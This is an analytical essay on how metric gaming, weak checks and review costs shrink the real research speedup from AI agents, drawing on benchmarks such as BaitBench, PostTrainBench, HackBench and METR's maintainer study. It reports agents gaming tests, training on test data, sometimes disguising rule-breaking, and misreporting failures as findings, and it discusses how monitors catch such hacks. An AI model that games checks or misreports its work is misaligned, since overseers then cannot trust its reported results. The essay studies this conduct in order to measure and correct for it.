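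Some contamination may have been accidental. One benchmark's public files label the test questions "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly used them as training data. The auditor can miss violations or raise false alarms. Li and colleagues report that the PostTrainBench team later had to re-audit its public ranking after agents found further ways around the rules.

Claude Opus 4.6 received 12 flags in 84 PostTrainBench runs, or about 14 per cent if each flag concerned a different run, but it gamed 76 per cent of its BaitBench runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro gamed 62 per cent of its BaitBench runs and received no flags in PostTrainBench. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate in BaitBench but broke the rules on four PostTrainBench benchmarks. An agent's rate in one setting therefore doesn't reliably predict its rate in another, or even whether it will cheat more than other agents.

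Instructions seem to matter more on these tasks than in BaitBench. In a pilot study, Prasad and colleagues removed the PostTrainBench rules that forbid particular kinds of cheating, and the agent cheated in four of five runs. Li and colleagues also found that agents rarely hacked when the instructions explicitly prohibited it. Prasad and colleagues' pilot also tested five agents on autoresearch, an open-source project in which agents repeatedly adjust the training of a small language model. None of them cheated, even when told that a funding demonstration depended on strong results or given targets they couldn't reach. The pilot had only a few runs, so it can't rule out a modest rate of cheating.

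One explanation Prasad and colleagues offer is that an open-ended task gives an agent an almost endless supply of legitimate small changes to try, while in BaitBench honest improvement soon runs out and only the shortcut can raise the score further. Their dataset-size results fit this explanation, since the average rate fell from 70.7 per cent with 100 rows to 47.9 per cent with 100,000, where the honest pattern is easier to learn. In PostTrainBench, too, some of the clearest violations came after hours of failed attempts. If the explanation is right, laboratories should expect more gaming on problems that are too hard for their agents, which may include those they most want to automate.

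### Metrics that mislead without any cheating

A code change can pass automated tests even though the project's developers would reject it. METR (2026) measured how often this happens on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects in which a solution counts as correct if it passes automated tests. METR asked four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 changes written by AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers covered three projects and weren't told whether a person or a model had written each change.

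Maintainers can also be inconsistent or overly strict, so METR mixed in 47 changes that people had written and the projects had adopted. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these, and METR treated that rate as a perfect score. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the automated tests. The models' success rate was on average 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by the tests.

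Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code, so the gain measured by the tests was not real. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which revision might fix. The agents got only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. METR expects that better prompting would remove many of the problems. The human-written fixes in the sample changed only about 17 lines on average, so the study is weak evidence about large pieces of work.

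METR also compared trends over time, which bear on whether friction slows the growth of the speedup. The models' scores on the automated tests rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the rate at which maintainers accepted their work, a difference significant only at the 10 per cent level. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, the difference went the other way. The study is good evidence that test scores overstated useful work, but it can't establish that the overstatement was growing.

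Automated tests can also understate performance. OpenAI points out that developers often write tests to check one particular change, and such tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. METR looked for this error in a small sample and found it in 1 of 27 problems, too few to cancel the overstatement.

Even perplexity, one of the most basic measures of a language model, can mislead. It measures how well the model predicts text, and a perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next word or word fragment as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Researchers usually use its logarithm, called the loss. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies use loss and other measurements to set common limits on their models, and that companies not pass each limit until they can understand and monitor their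 models well enough.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is easy to game because a company can shift the figure by changing how it sets up training or formats the evaluation. A company facing a limit would want its model to look worse at prediction than it is. A research agent told to lower the loss could instead make its model look better, and so report progress that reflects only a change in the measurement.

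Loss can also hide real progress. Kaplan notes that it doesn't capture what a model learns from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. A laboratory that judged its agents' work by loss alone would have missed those improvements.

### Research with no score to raise

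Much research has no single score to improve, so an agent must decide which experiments are worth running and what the results show. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do this, using two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet published. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built to handle.

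Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, but not its methods or findings. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and access to chips for experiments. The agents searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's version on the conference's six-point scale. One paper got a 2, meaning reject, and the other a 1, meaning strong reject.

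The papers failed, but not because the agents faked success. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and code and found no significant reward hacking. The agents started with attractive claims but dropped those that the experiments didn't support. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the agent in charge caught the error each time. Before the experiment, 7 of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would select favourable results or analyses.

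The agents drew unjustified negative conclusions instead. They tried promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them within hours, and presented the failures as general findings. One grader called it "a huge leap" to go from a few failed signals to the claim that no useful signal exists. Errors like this can make a laboratory abandon good ideas, but they inflate the apparent speedup only if someone is counting finished papers. Otherwise, a rejected paper adds nothing to measured progress, so a forecaster has nothing to deduct for it.

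Kirgis and colleagues list many limits to their study. It covered only two papers and five runs, two of which were pilots. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on the same questions and may have preferred their own approaches. The software that ran the agents was general-purpose and sometimes crashed, although a repeat on one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software produced similar failures. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model. Some of the lead researchers were already known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself into superintelligence, and their views could have influenced the study's design and interpretation.

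Nobody knows how much AI progress depends on open-ended research of this kind, which is the most important limitation for forecasts. Laboratories may get most of their gains from tasks with clear metrics, where agents do much better. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reports that early evidence from a new test called InnovationEval also suggests the answer is no, but partial automation can still speed up research.

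On tasks with clear metrics, some of automated researchers' gains have held up in further tests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 agents devise training methods to reduce ten faults in AI models, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, in longer test conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These results cover only the best methods, so they don't show what share of all the reported improvements were real.

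### How many hacks would a monitor find?

The damage from gaming depends on how much of it a laboratory catches. Li and colleagues' test, HackBench, measures how well language models find hacks by reading the full record of an agent's work. It contains 169 records from 13 machine-learning research tasks, and every record includes at least one hack.

The agent hacked on its own in 41 of the records. These natural cases were too few and too similar for a broad test, so Li and colleagues created another 128 by having a language model insert a hack into a real run and change the later output to match. Finding a hack means searching through a lot of ordinary work, since the median record has more than a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is part of a hack.

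Each monitor had to list the commands that made up the hack. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, found 73 per cent of these commands on average, and 70 per cent of the commands it flagged were part of the hack. Its combined score on these two measures was 64.9 out of 100. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 61.5, and the other six models all scored below 53.

Li and colleagues included only runs with hacks in HackBench, so it can't show how often agents hack or how often a monitor would raise a false alarm about an honest run. Its task is also harder in one respect than a laboratory's, because the monitor must identify exactly which command made a result suspect, while a laboratory only needs to know whether the result is suspect. A laboratory can also combine a monitor with a test on fresh data, which would catch many of the hacks that the monitor misses.

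### From a hacking rate to a discount

A simple calculation shows how far a hacking rate can be from the share of adopted gains that are false. Suppose that agents game a share h of the runs in which they report a gain. Reviewers catch a share d of the gamed runs and never reject an honest one. The false share of the gains that the laboratory adopts is then

h(1 − d) / (1 − hd).

The table applies this to the BaitBench average of 57 per cent and to Claude Opus 4.6's 14 per cent in PostTrainBench. The 73 per cent detection rate is taken from the best monitor's result in HackBench, and the 95 per cent rate is a guess at what a monitor and fresh data might achieve together.

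| Runs gamed | Gamed runs caught | False share of adopted gains |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | None | 57% |
| 57% | 73% | 26% |
| 57% | 95% | 6% |
| 14% | None | 14% |
| 14% | 73% | 4% |
| 14% | 95% | 1% |

Even the lower figures for BaitBench are probably too high for ordinary research, because every BaitBench task has a planted shortcut. If only one research task in five had an equally easy shortcut, and agents never gamed the others, the same behaviour would produce a hacking rate of about 11 per cent.

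When reviewers catch a gamed run, the laboratory has to rerun the experiment. With 14 per cent of runs gamed and 73 per cent of those caught, reviewers discard about a tenth of all runs, so the laboratory needs about 11 per cent more runs to get the same number of accepted results. The extra runs hardly matter if each takes minutes on one chip. If the discarded runs waste a tenth of all the laboratory's experiment compute, software progress slows by about 5 per cent, based on the exponent of 0.45 that Redwood Research uses.

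PostTrainBench penalises detected gaming by giving a flagged run the score of the untrained model. Claude Opus 4.6 had the most flags and still came first, with an average of 23.2 per cent against 7.5 per cent for the untrained models. That average already excludes gains from the gaming that the auditor found, so subtracting another 14 per cent would count the same loss twice.

A hacking rate can also understate the problem, because laboratories usually adopt the best of many attempts, and gamed runs tend to score high. In Prasad and colleagues' pilot with the PostTrainBench rules removed, the cheating runs scored between 70 and 99 per cent on a coding test within four hours, while the best run without cheating reached 68 per cent after ten hours.

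Suppose a laboratory runs ten agents on a problem and keeps the highest score. If each agent has a 14 per cent chance of gaming the metric, and a gamed score always beats a legitimate one, the top score will be gamed 78 per cent of the time. If a monitor first removes 73 per cent of the gamed runs, that falls to about 32 per cent. Checking the top-scoring run is therefore much more valuable than checking a run chosen at random, and a laboratory that doesn't check it could lose far more than its average rate of gaming suggests.

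Only gaming beyond the usual human error rate counts as friction. METR's study includes a human baseline, but BaitBench and PostTrainBench do not measure how often people would take the same shortcuts under the same conditions.

Newer models may also behave differently. BaitBench and PostTrainBench tested models from early 2026 or before, and METR's maintainers reviewed even older ones. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, describes a report in which the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Rank and colleagues worry about the opposite trend, because their highest-scoring agent broke the rules most often and sometimes tried to disguise this. A fall in detected cheating could mean that agents cheat less or that they hide it better. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model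 capabilities are improving rapidly*, say that the newest models are also becoming harder to measure.

### Following changes after adoption

To discount claimed gains, a forecaster needs to know what share of the changes that laboratories adopt turn out to be worthless. A laboratory could measure this by listing the changes its agents contributed to the main training run over six months, along with each one's claimed gain, and then training models without those changes to see how much each one really added. The share should be weighted by claimed gain, since one large false gain can matter more than many small ones.

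The laboratory would need to do the same for changes that people found without AI. If the agents' changes retain 72 per cent of their claimed gain on re-testing and the human researchers' changes retain 90 per cent, the agents' changes deliver 0.72 / 0.90, or 80 per cent, of the gain a forecaster would expect from the human record. The discount for false gains is then 20 per cent, and it applies only to the agents' contribution. Time spent on checking and rerunning would be a separate deduction.

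Repeating the measurement with each new generation of models would show whether the loss is growing. If it is, that would justify discounting the forecast growth rate as well as the forecast level.

Re-testing would be expensive and imperfect. No laboratory is likely to retrain its largest model once for every change, so it would have to re-test a random sample of changes, test changes in groups or use smaller models. Tests on smaller models would not catch gains that disappear only at full scale. Some changes work only in combination, which makes it hard to credit each one separately. For ordinary software, it would be cheaper to compare the shares of agent-written and human-written code that engineers later remove or rewrite.

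None of the studies above tracked whether changes were adopted in a leading laboratory's main training run. METR came closer than most by re-running agents' solutions to the NanoGPT speedrun to check whether the reported gains could be reproduced, but it covered only one small task. Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have the records needed to track adoption in their own models, and publishing even a sample would give forecasters a better basis for reducing their estimates than any hacking rate.

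## What does checking cost, and can it be automated?

A laboratory that can't trust its first test of an idea has to run a second. Suppose its agents propose 100 ideas for training models with less computing power, and 5 of them would help. A quick test on a small model uses one unit of computing power per idea. It passes 80 per cent of the good ideas and 10 per cent of the bad ones, which on average leaves 4 real gains and 9.5 false ones. To tell them apart, the laboratory runs all 13.5 through a careful test that uses three units per idea and, for simplicity, never makes a mistake.

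The quick tests use 100 units of computing power and the careful ones use 40.5, for a total of 140.5. If the quick test passed no bad ideas, the laboratory could skip the careful tests and get the same 4 gains with 100 units. Output per unit of computing power is therefore 71 per cent of what it would be with a trustworthy quick test. If half the bad ideas pass the quick test, perhaps because agents have learned to game it, 47.5 false gains go on to the careful test. The total rises to 254.5 units, and output per unit falls to 39 per cent.

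Good ideas are rare, so most of the extra computing power goes to bad ones. The loss depends mainly on the share of bad ideas that pass, multiplied by the computing power a careful test needs. The table shows output per unit of computing power for different values of these two factors.

| Price of a careful test, in quick tests | 10% of bad ideas pass | 50% of bad ideas pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 95% |
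| 3 | 71% | 39% |
| 30 | 20% | 6% |

If a careful test needs little computing power, a laboratory loses little even when its agents game the quick test constantly. But a laboratory whose careful test uses as much computing power as 30 quick tests will use most of its computing power on checks, even if the quick test is fairly good. A high hacking rate therefore matters much more in some kinds of research than in others.

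A well-run laboratory can limit the damage by dropping the quick test when it passes too many bad ideas. If half the bad ideas pass and a careful test takes 3 units, each real gain takes about 64 units. Running the careful test on all 100 ideas instead would take 300 units and find all 5 good ones, at 60 units each.

Only errors beyond the usual human rate count as friction. If human researchers' quick tests pass 10 per cent of bad ideas and agents' tests pass 50 per cent, people need 140.5 units of compute and agents need 254.5 for the same result, so agents get 55 per cent as much from each unit. With Redwood Research's exponent of 0.45 for experiment compute, software progress would be about 23 per cent slower than if agents' tests were as reliable as people's.

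### Work that a program can check

Checking takes the fewest resources when it is done by a program that an agent can run as often as needed. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated the time horizon of public models in March 2026 on software tasks that need no new ideas and take little effort and few resources to verify. He put it somewhere between a month and several years at a 50 per cent success rate. That was about 20 times as long as on METR's test tasks, when he had expected about 4 times. He thought the horizon at 90 per cent reliability was much shorter.

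Greenblatt's explanation is that an agent can write its own tests and then spend a very long time improving its program against them. The agent still makes poor decisions, but failed tests expose many of them before they do lasting harm. Several agents can write tests separately, so that one agent's misunderstanding doesn't spoil the whole project. Easy checks also help AI companies train the models in the first place, because a program can grade the training tasks.

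He tried this on two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of work. After he gave them an hour or two of written guidance, the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one project they matched or nearly matched a large commercial program in some respects, though their version had bugs and missing features. The code quality was low in both projects.

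Easy checks helped less on an AI research task, where the agents had to improve something that people had already optimised well. Greenblatt judged that they made as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. They spent most of their time on small adjustments. They were poor at deciding which ideas to pursue and at finding new ones, and a test that shows an idea has failed may not help an agent think of a better one.

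Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents did better on a research problem where results were easy to check. They outperformed 28 experienced researchers at reducing ten faults in AI models. Each fault had a score, so the agents could try a training method, measure the result and try again. But people had already identified the faults and worked out how to measure them, which may be the harder part of such research.

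Agents can also check each other. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote studies and reviewed one another's work. They kept a record linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication.

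Maier concludes that the agents were reliable checkers when they ran the code, though they produced few new ideas. Most of their experiments used language models with at most 14 billion parameters, so rerunning one took relatively little compute. The same agents couldn't have checked a claim about a leading company's largest model by rerunning the experiment. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) also reports that the research was rigorous but the agents still needed human guidance.

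### Can agents write the tests?

Someone has to write the tests that make checking easy, and replace them once models have mastered them. If only people can do this well, writing tests will become a bottleneck as agents improve. Li and colleagues studied this problem using AutoBenchmark, a procedure in which an agent designs a benchmark for other research agents and revises it over ten rounds.

The agent ran on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. In each round it produced ten tasks, each with instructions, a grading program and a solution to prove that it was possible. Muse Spark and a weaker model then attempted them. Low scores can come from impossible tasks or faulty graders as well as from a good benchmark, so Muse Spark also judged each version of the benchmark on its validity, correctness, feasibility, usefulness and overall quality. The procedure selected the version on which Muse Spark scored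 lowest among those that passed all five judgments.

Claude Opus 5, which had played no part in the design, scored 98.0 out of 100 on the benchmark that the agent built without human direction. A better model could gain at most two points, so the benchmark would be nearly useless for detecting real progress. Opus 5 scored 65.9 on a benchmark that the agent built with detailed human direction.

The comparison may overstate the effect of human direction. The 98.0 comes from a single run in which the agent chose its own subject, while the 65.9 comes from a benchmark about whether authors' replies to reviewers resolve the criticisms. People who gave detailed direction also supplied selected source material. The table shows results for a single subject, with only the level of direction changed.

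| Subject of the benchmark | Opus 5's score with a one-sentence brief | With detailed direction and sources |
|---|---|---|
| Judging replies to reviewers | 83.1 | 65.9 |
| Avoiding research ideas that have already failed | 90.7 | 84.4 |

Detailed direction helped with both subjects, but much less with the second. A third benchmark, about bugs that make a trained model worse without causing an error message, provided a cleaner comparison. Li and colleagues let the agent work alone for five rounds, then split the run into two branches and gave human advice to only one. That branch ended with the harder benchmark.

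AutoBenchmark also offers some evidence in favour of automated checking. Muse Spark, as judge, found that some tasks leaked their answers in supposedly neutral files, that others used textbook bugs that models had probably memorised, and that one cited source was only a saved copy of a website's home page. Muse Spark had also designed the tasks, so a model can catch at least some of its own mistakes when it reviews its work separately. Li and colleagues expect stronger models to need less human help.

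### Judging an idea before testing it

Agents can propose far more ideas than a laboratory has chips to test. If they propose 1,000 ideas instead of 100, a laboratory that still has 140.5 units of computing power can screen only 100 of them. The extra ideas are useful only if someone can pick out the better ones with less computing power than a quick test uses. An AI system that reads proposals could do this with very little, if its judgment were good.

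In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can spot flawed experimental designs. They extracted 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and removed the results. They labeled each proposal sound or unsound based on the reviewers' scores for the original paper, leaving out papers that had middling scores or that reviewers disagreed about. Twelve models then judged whether each proposed experiment could properly test its hypothesis.

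With an ordinary prompt, the models passed an average of 91.8 per cent of the sound proposals and 74.0 per cent of the unsound ones. When they were told to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, these averages fell to 36.2 and 19.9 per cent. Individual models differed widely. Under the strict prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal, while Claude Opus 4.6 passed 66.4 per cent of the sound ones and 27.8 per cent of the unsound ones.

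The reviewers had seen the full papers, including results, so they may have spotted flaws that weren't visible in the proposals. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without the results. Under the ordinary prompt, the models still passed 64.8 per cent of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. The newest models in the study date from early 2026, and later ones may do better.

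Ho and colleagues conclude that models aren't yet reliable enough to make this decision alone. But even an unreliable model can save money if ideas cost almost nothing. Suppose a model reads the 100 ideas in the opening example before the quick test. It passes good ideas at the average rate for sound proposals and bad ideas at the average rate for unsound ones. Assume its mistakes are unrelated to those of the quick test.

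| Judge before the quick test | Real gains found per 100 ideas | Computing power per real gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 35 units |
| Ordinary prompt | 3.7 | 29 units |
| Strict prompt | 1.4 | 21 units |

The strict judge rejects most of the good ideas but reduces the cost of each real gain by 40 per cent. A laboratory should accept that trade if it has an endless supply of new ideas, but not if good ideas are scarce or the judge tends to reject the most valuable ones. Sound design is only part of what makes an idea good, because a well-designed experiment can still test something that doesn't matter.

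*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested the broader skill of choosing between research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The benchmark has 92 pairs in which a confident researcher scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Claude Fable 5 chose the higher-scored proposal 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the model's improvement over chance was a little over a third of the researchers' improvement.

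Nearly all the other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at general agent tasks. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the benchmark can't rank most of these models. But the results provide no evidence that research judgment improves automatically as models get better at other work.

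The human result is less impressive than 77 per cent sounds. Baig and colleagues found that before researchers discussed the proposals, their preferences matched only 53 per cent of the time, barely more than chance. Discussion and a focus on confident judgments raised this to 68 per cent, and keeping only pairs with a large difference in scores raised it further. A laboratory may therefore lose little by replacing people's quick first judgments with a model's.

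A commenter on the LessWrong forum post about *TASTE* calculated that researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web during the test. Fable 5's score rose from 48 to 60 per cent when it reasoned for longer, but most of the other models didn't improve consistently.

Some of the models' errors look fixable. The models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on pairs written for the same question, though there were only 18 such pairs. On the other 74, Fable 5 scored 69 per cent, fairly close to the human figure. Models also changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 points when the two proposals swapped places, which a laboratory can partly correct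 by asking in both orders and averaging the answers.

Nobody carried out the proposals in TASTE, so agreement with researchers does not show that a judgement was right. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) came closer to testing this by having agents propose and rank 415 small experiments based on seven recent papers. A separate agent then attempted every experiment, whatever its rank. Three AI auditors judged 194 of the results sound, valuable and new. The agents' first choices matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks would have, but Kanke could not show that they were better than the experiment the agent had written down first.

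This weakness also shows up when models propose a whole research project. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals, based on literature up to 2025, with papers that researchers published in 2026. The models found the same topics as the researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. In blind ratings by experts, the AI proposals fell furthest below the human papers on expected success. The proposals whose ideas no human paper shared did worst, so people probably had good reason to avoid those ideas.

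Letting agents run experiments doesn't fully make up for poor choices. Owen describes InnovationEval, in which agents tried to invent a training technique as good as a recently published one they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the published method's improvement, after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. According to the article's subtitle, AI "will claim otherwise", so a laboratory would also have to check the agents' claims of success.

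### Work that a person has to repair

Checking takes researchers' time as well as computing power. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, tested models on its own work and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. In the October round, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

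*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, but that a manager would have rejected or sent back the result of every task. Someone would still have to find and correct each mistake. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output length limit too low, so 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

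An AI that scores 65 per cent may save much less than 65 per cent of the work. Suppose a task takes a person ten hours, and reviewing the AI's version takes two. If the unmet requirements make up 35 per cent of the original work, fixing them takes another 3.5 hours, and the person finishes 1.8 times as fast. If they are the hard parts and make up 70 per cent of the work, review and repair take nine hours, and the speedup is only 1.1. Hong and colleagues suspect that the models tended to meet the easier requirements. For example, the models produced promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

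The time saved jumps once people no longer have to inspect every result. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Until a model is that reliable at a task, the time people spend reviewing its work limits the speedup, however fast the model gets.

In November, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models met the employee standard, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

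Using another model to review research would save people's time, but a model that only reads the work may be biased towards work like its own. A reviewer with the same biases as the author will tend to approve the author's mistakes, and adding more copies of that reviewer won't help. Two reviewers that each miss half of all errors will together miss a quarter if their misses are independent, but still half if they always miss the same errors. A test that runs the code or uses fresh data avoids much of this problem because it doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

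### Which parts of AI research have cheap checks?

The checks available to a lab depend on the kind of work. The table draws mainly on a Redwood Research essay that separates the parts of AI research that are easy to verify from those that are not.

| Kind of work | A reliable check | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Faster kernels (small programs that run basic operations on a chip) and other code with a precise specification | Compare the output with a slow version known to be correct, and time both | Low |
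| Prompts and the software around a model | Run a good benchmark and some fresh questions | Low |
| Lower training loss in a small model | Repeat the training several times and average the results | Low |
| Practice tasks for reinforcement learning | Inspect a sample, then train a model on them | Uncertain |
| Changes to the largest training runs | Train a model at or near full size | Very high |
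| Choice of research goals | Wait to see what the research leads to | No direct check |

Checking kernels is close to ideal for automation. If a program compares the answers as well as the speed, it can catch an agent that skips the calculation, as one did when it returned dummy text during a speed test. Loss at small scale is nearly as easy to measure, if the laboratory fixes the evaluation in advance and repeats runs to average out noise. But the result applies only to the small model, and the laboratory usually wants to know whether the improvement will also appear in a large one.

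Answering that second question can be extremely resource-intensive. In the opening example, if a full-scale test takes 30 units and the quick test passes 10 per cent of bad ideas, each real gain takes about 126 units. The laboratory can reduce this by first running the 13.5 surviving ideas through a medium-sized test. If that test takes 3 units and has the same error rates as the quick one, about 3.2 good ideas and 0.95 bad ones go on to full scale, and the total per real gain falls to 83 units. The reduction would be smaller if bad ideas that passed the quick test also tended to pass the medium-sized one, as would happen with ideas that work at small and medium scale and fail only in the largest models.

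Full-scale runs are also hard to optimise by trial and error. An agent that rewrites part of a training system can't always show that its version behaves identically, because some changes that save time also affect how well the model learns. Redwood Research argues that an AI would need research taste equal to the best people's to use such expensive experiments as efficiently as they do. In spring 2026, it thought AI was at least several years from that level at the current rate of progress.

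How much this slows a laboratory depends on how much of its progress needs expensive checks or good taste. Greenblatt thinks little of today's AI research consists purely of tasks that are cheap to verify and need no new ideas, because most projects involve expensive experiments, or judgment in designing and interpreting them. But he believes much current progress comes from fairly unimaginative research, so very fast engineers with mediocre taste could still speed it up a great deal. In his own attempts to automate safety research, he often made up for the agents' poor judgment by having them work more thoroughly than a person would and run many low-value experiments, which works only while each experiment is cheap.

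Progress may also be faster where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as earlier models. Those three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a program can often verify the answer and companies can use that check in training. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

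If the same difference exists inside AI companies, researchers will spend less and less of their time on the easily checked parts of research, and the pace of research will depend increasingly on large experiments and the choice of what to work on. This could slow the growth of the research speedup even if the hacking rate stayed the same. But if a forecasting model already counts the time people spend choosing goals and supervising the largest runs, it needs a further discount only for the extra checking that AI's contributions require.

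## How far do reports of faster work overstate faster research?

Outsiders who want to know how much AI speeds up research mostly have reports about work, such as how much code a company's engineers merge or how much faster its staff think they are. Anthropic's reported eightfold rise in code per person is a useful example of how much smaller the research speedup can be than the reported figure, because Kwa worked through it in July 2026 and stated his assumptions.

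The figure compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2021 to 2024, when code per person stayed flat. Anthropic refers to its typical engineer, but Kwa notes that the figure of 8 is an average over everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months. Anthropic itself calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the merged code.

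### From more code to more research

Kwa's basic estimate of researcher uplift uses a formula with two inputs:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of research time spent on coding before AI. If β is one half, the uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

The formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, which may be wrong in either direction. Code and thinking might go together like left and right shoes, so that extra code is nearly useless without extra thinking. Or they might replace each other as easily as butter and margarine. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is low for shoes and high for butter. The formula above has a σ of 1. For other values, Kwa used a more general version:

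U = (β × g^(σ − 1) + 1 − β)^(1 / (σ − 1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

U is researcher uplift, g is the factor by which code written per hour rises, and M is the factor by which total code rises, here 8. For each σ, only one value of g gives M = 8, and that value determines U.

| σ | Coding speedup per hour (g) | Share of time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
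| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes with σ because total code is coding speed multiplied by coding time, and σ affects how researchers divide their time. If code and other work are poor substitutes (σ = 0.5), researchers have little use for more code, so they move time from coding to thinking and experiments. An eightfold rise in code output then requires coding to be about 23 times as fast, which frees enough time to do two thirds more of everything else. If the two are close substitutes (σ = 3), researchers spend nearly the whole week coding, and a speedup of 4.2 is enough to produce the same rise. The larger speedup applies to work that adds less, so the uplift is nearly the same in both cases.

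The eightfold rise also rules out the extreme case in which extra code is worthless without matching extra thinking. In that case, researchers would at most double their code, because even instant coding would free only half the week for more thinking. Kwa also rejects a σ of 0.3 because it implies that Anthropic's researchers spend only 3.5 per cent of their time coding, which he finds implausible.

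The estimates agree across values of σ partly by luck. σ has almost no effect when code output has risen by a factor of about 7.4 (e²), which is close to the factor of 8 used here. If code output had risen 50-fold, a σ of 0.5 would give an uplift of 3.7 and a σ of 2 would give 13.5. The method will therefore become less precise as code output grows.

The coding share matters much more. Kwa set it at one half because that was roughly the median answer among people he asked. The simple formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if the share is 30 per cent and 4.3 if it is 70 per cent. Anthropic could narrow this range by publishing how its researchers divided their time before they had AI.

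### What the extra code is worth

The 2.83 is based on every new line of code being as valuable as an old one. AI probably speeds up throwaway scripts more than the code behind an expensive training run, so Kwa also split code into low-stakes and high-stakes work. He assumed that the two kinds can't easily replace each other and that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. If researchers used to spend half their coding time on low-stakes work, eight times as much code implies speedups of about 23 on low-stakes code and 2.8 on high-stakes code, and an uplift of 2.49. Raising the low-stakes share from 30 to 90 per cent lowers the uplift from 2.66 to 2.33. The discount is modest because even high-stakes code is written two to four times as fast.

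AI also tends to write more lines for the same function. Ten developers in METR's 2025 productivity trial added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI as on tasks where they could not. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central value, which reduces the 8 to about 4.4. Combining this with the uneven speedup gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. The line-count ratio comes from few people and from models that were already old by 2026.

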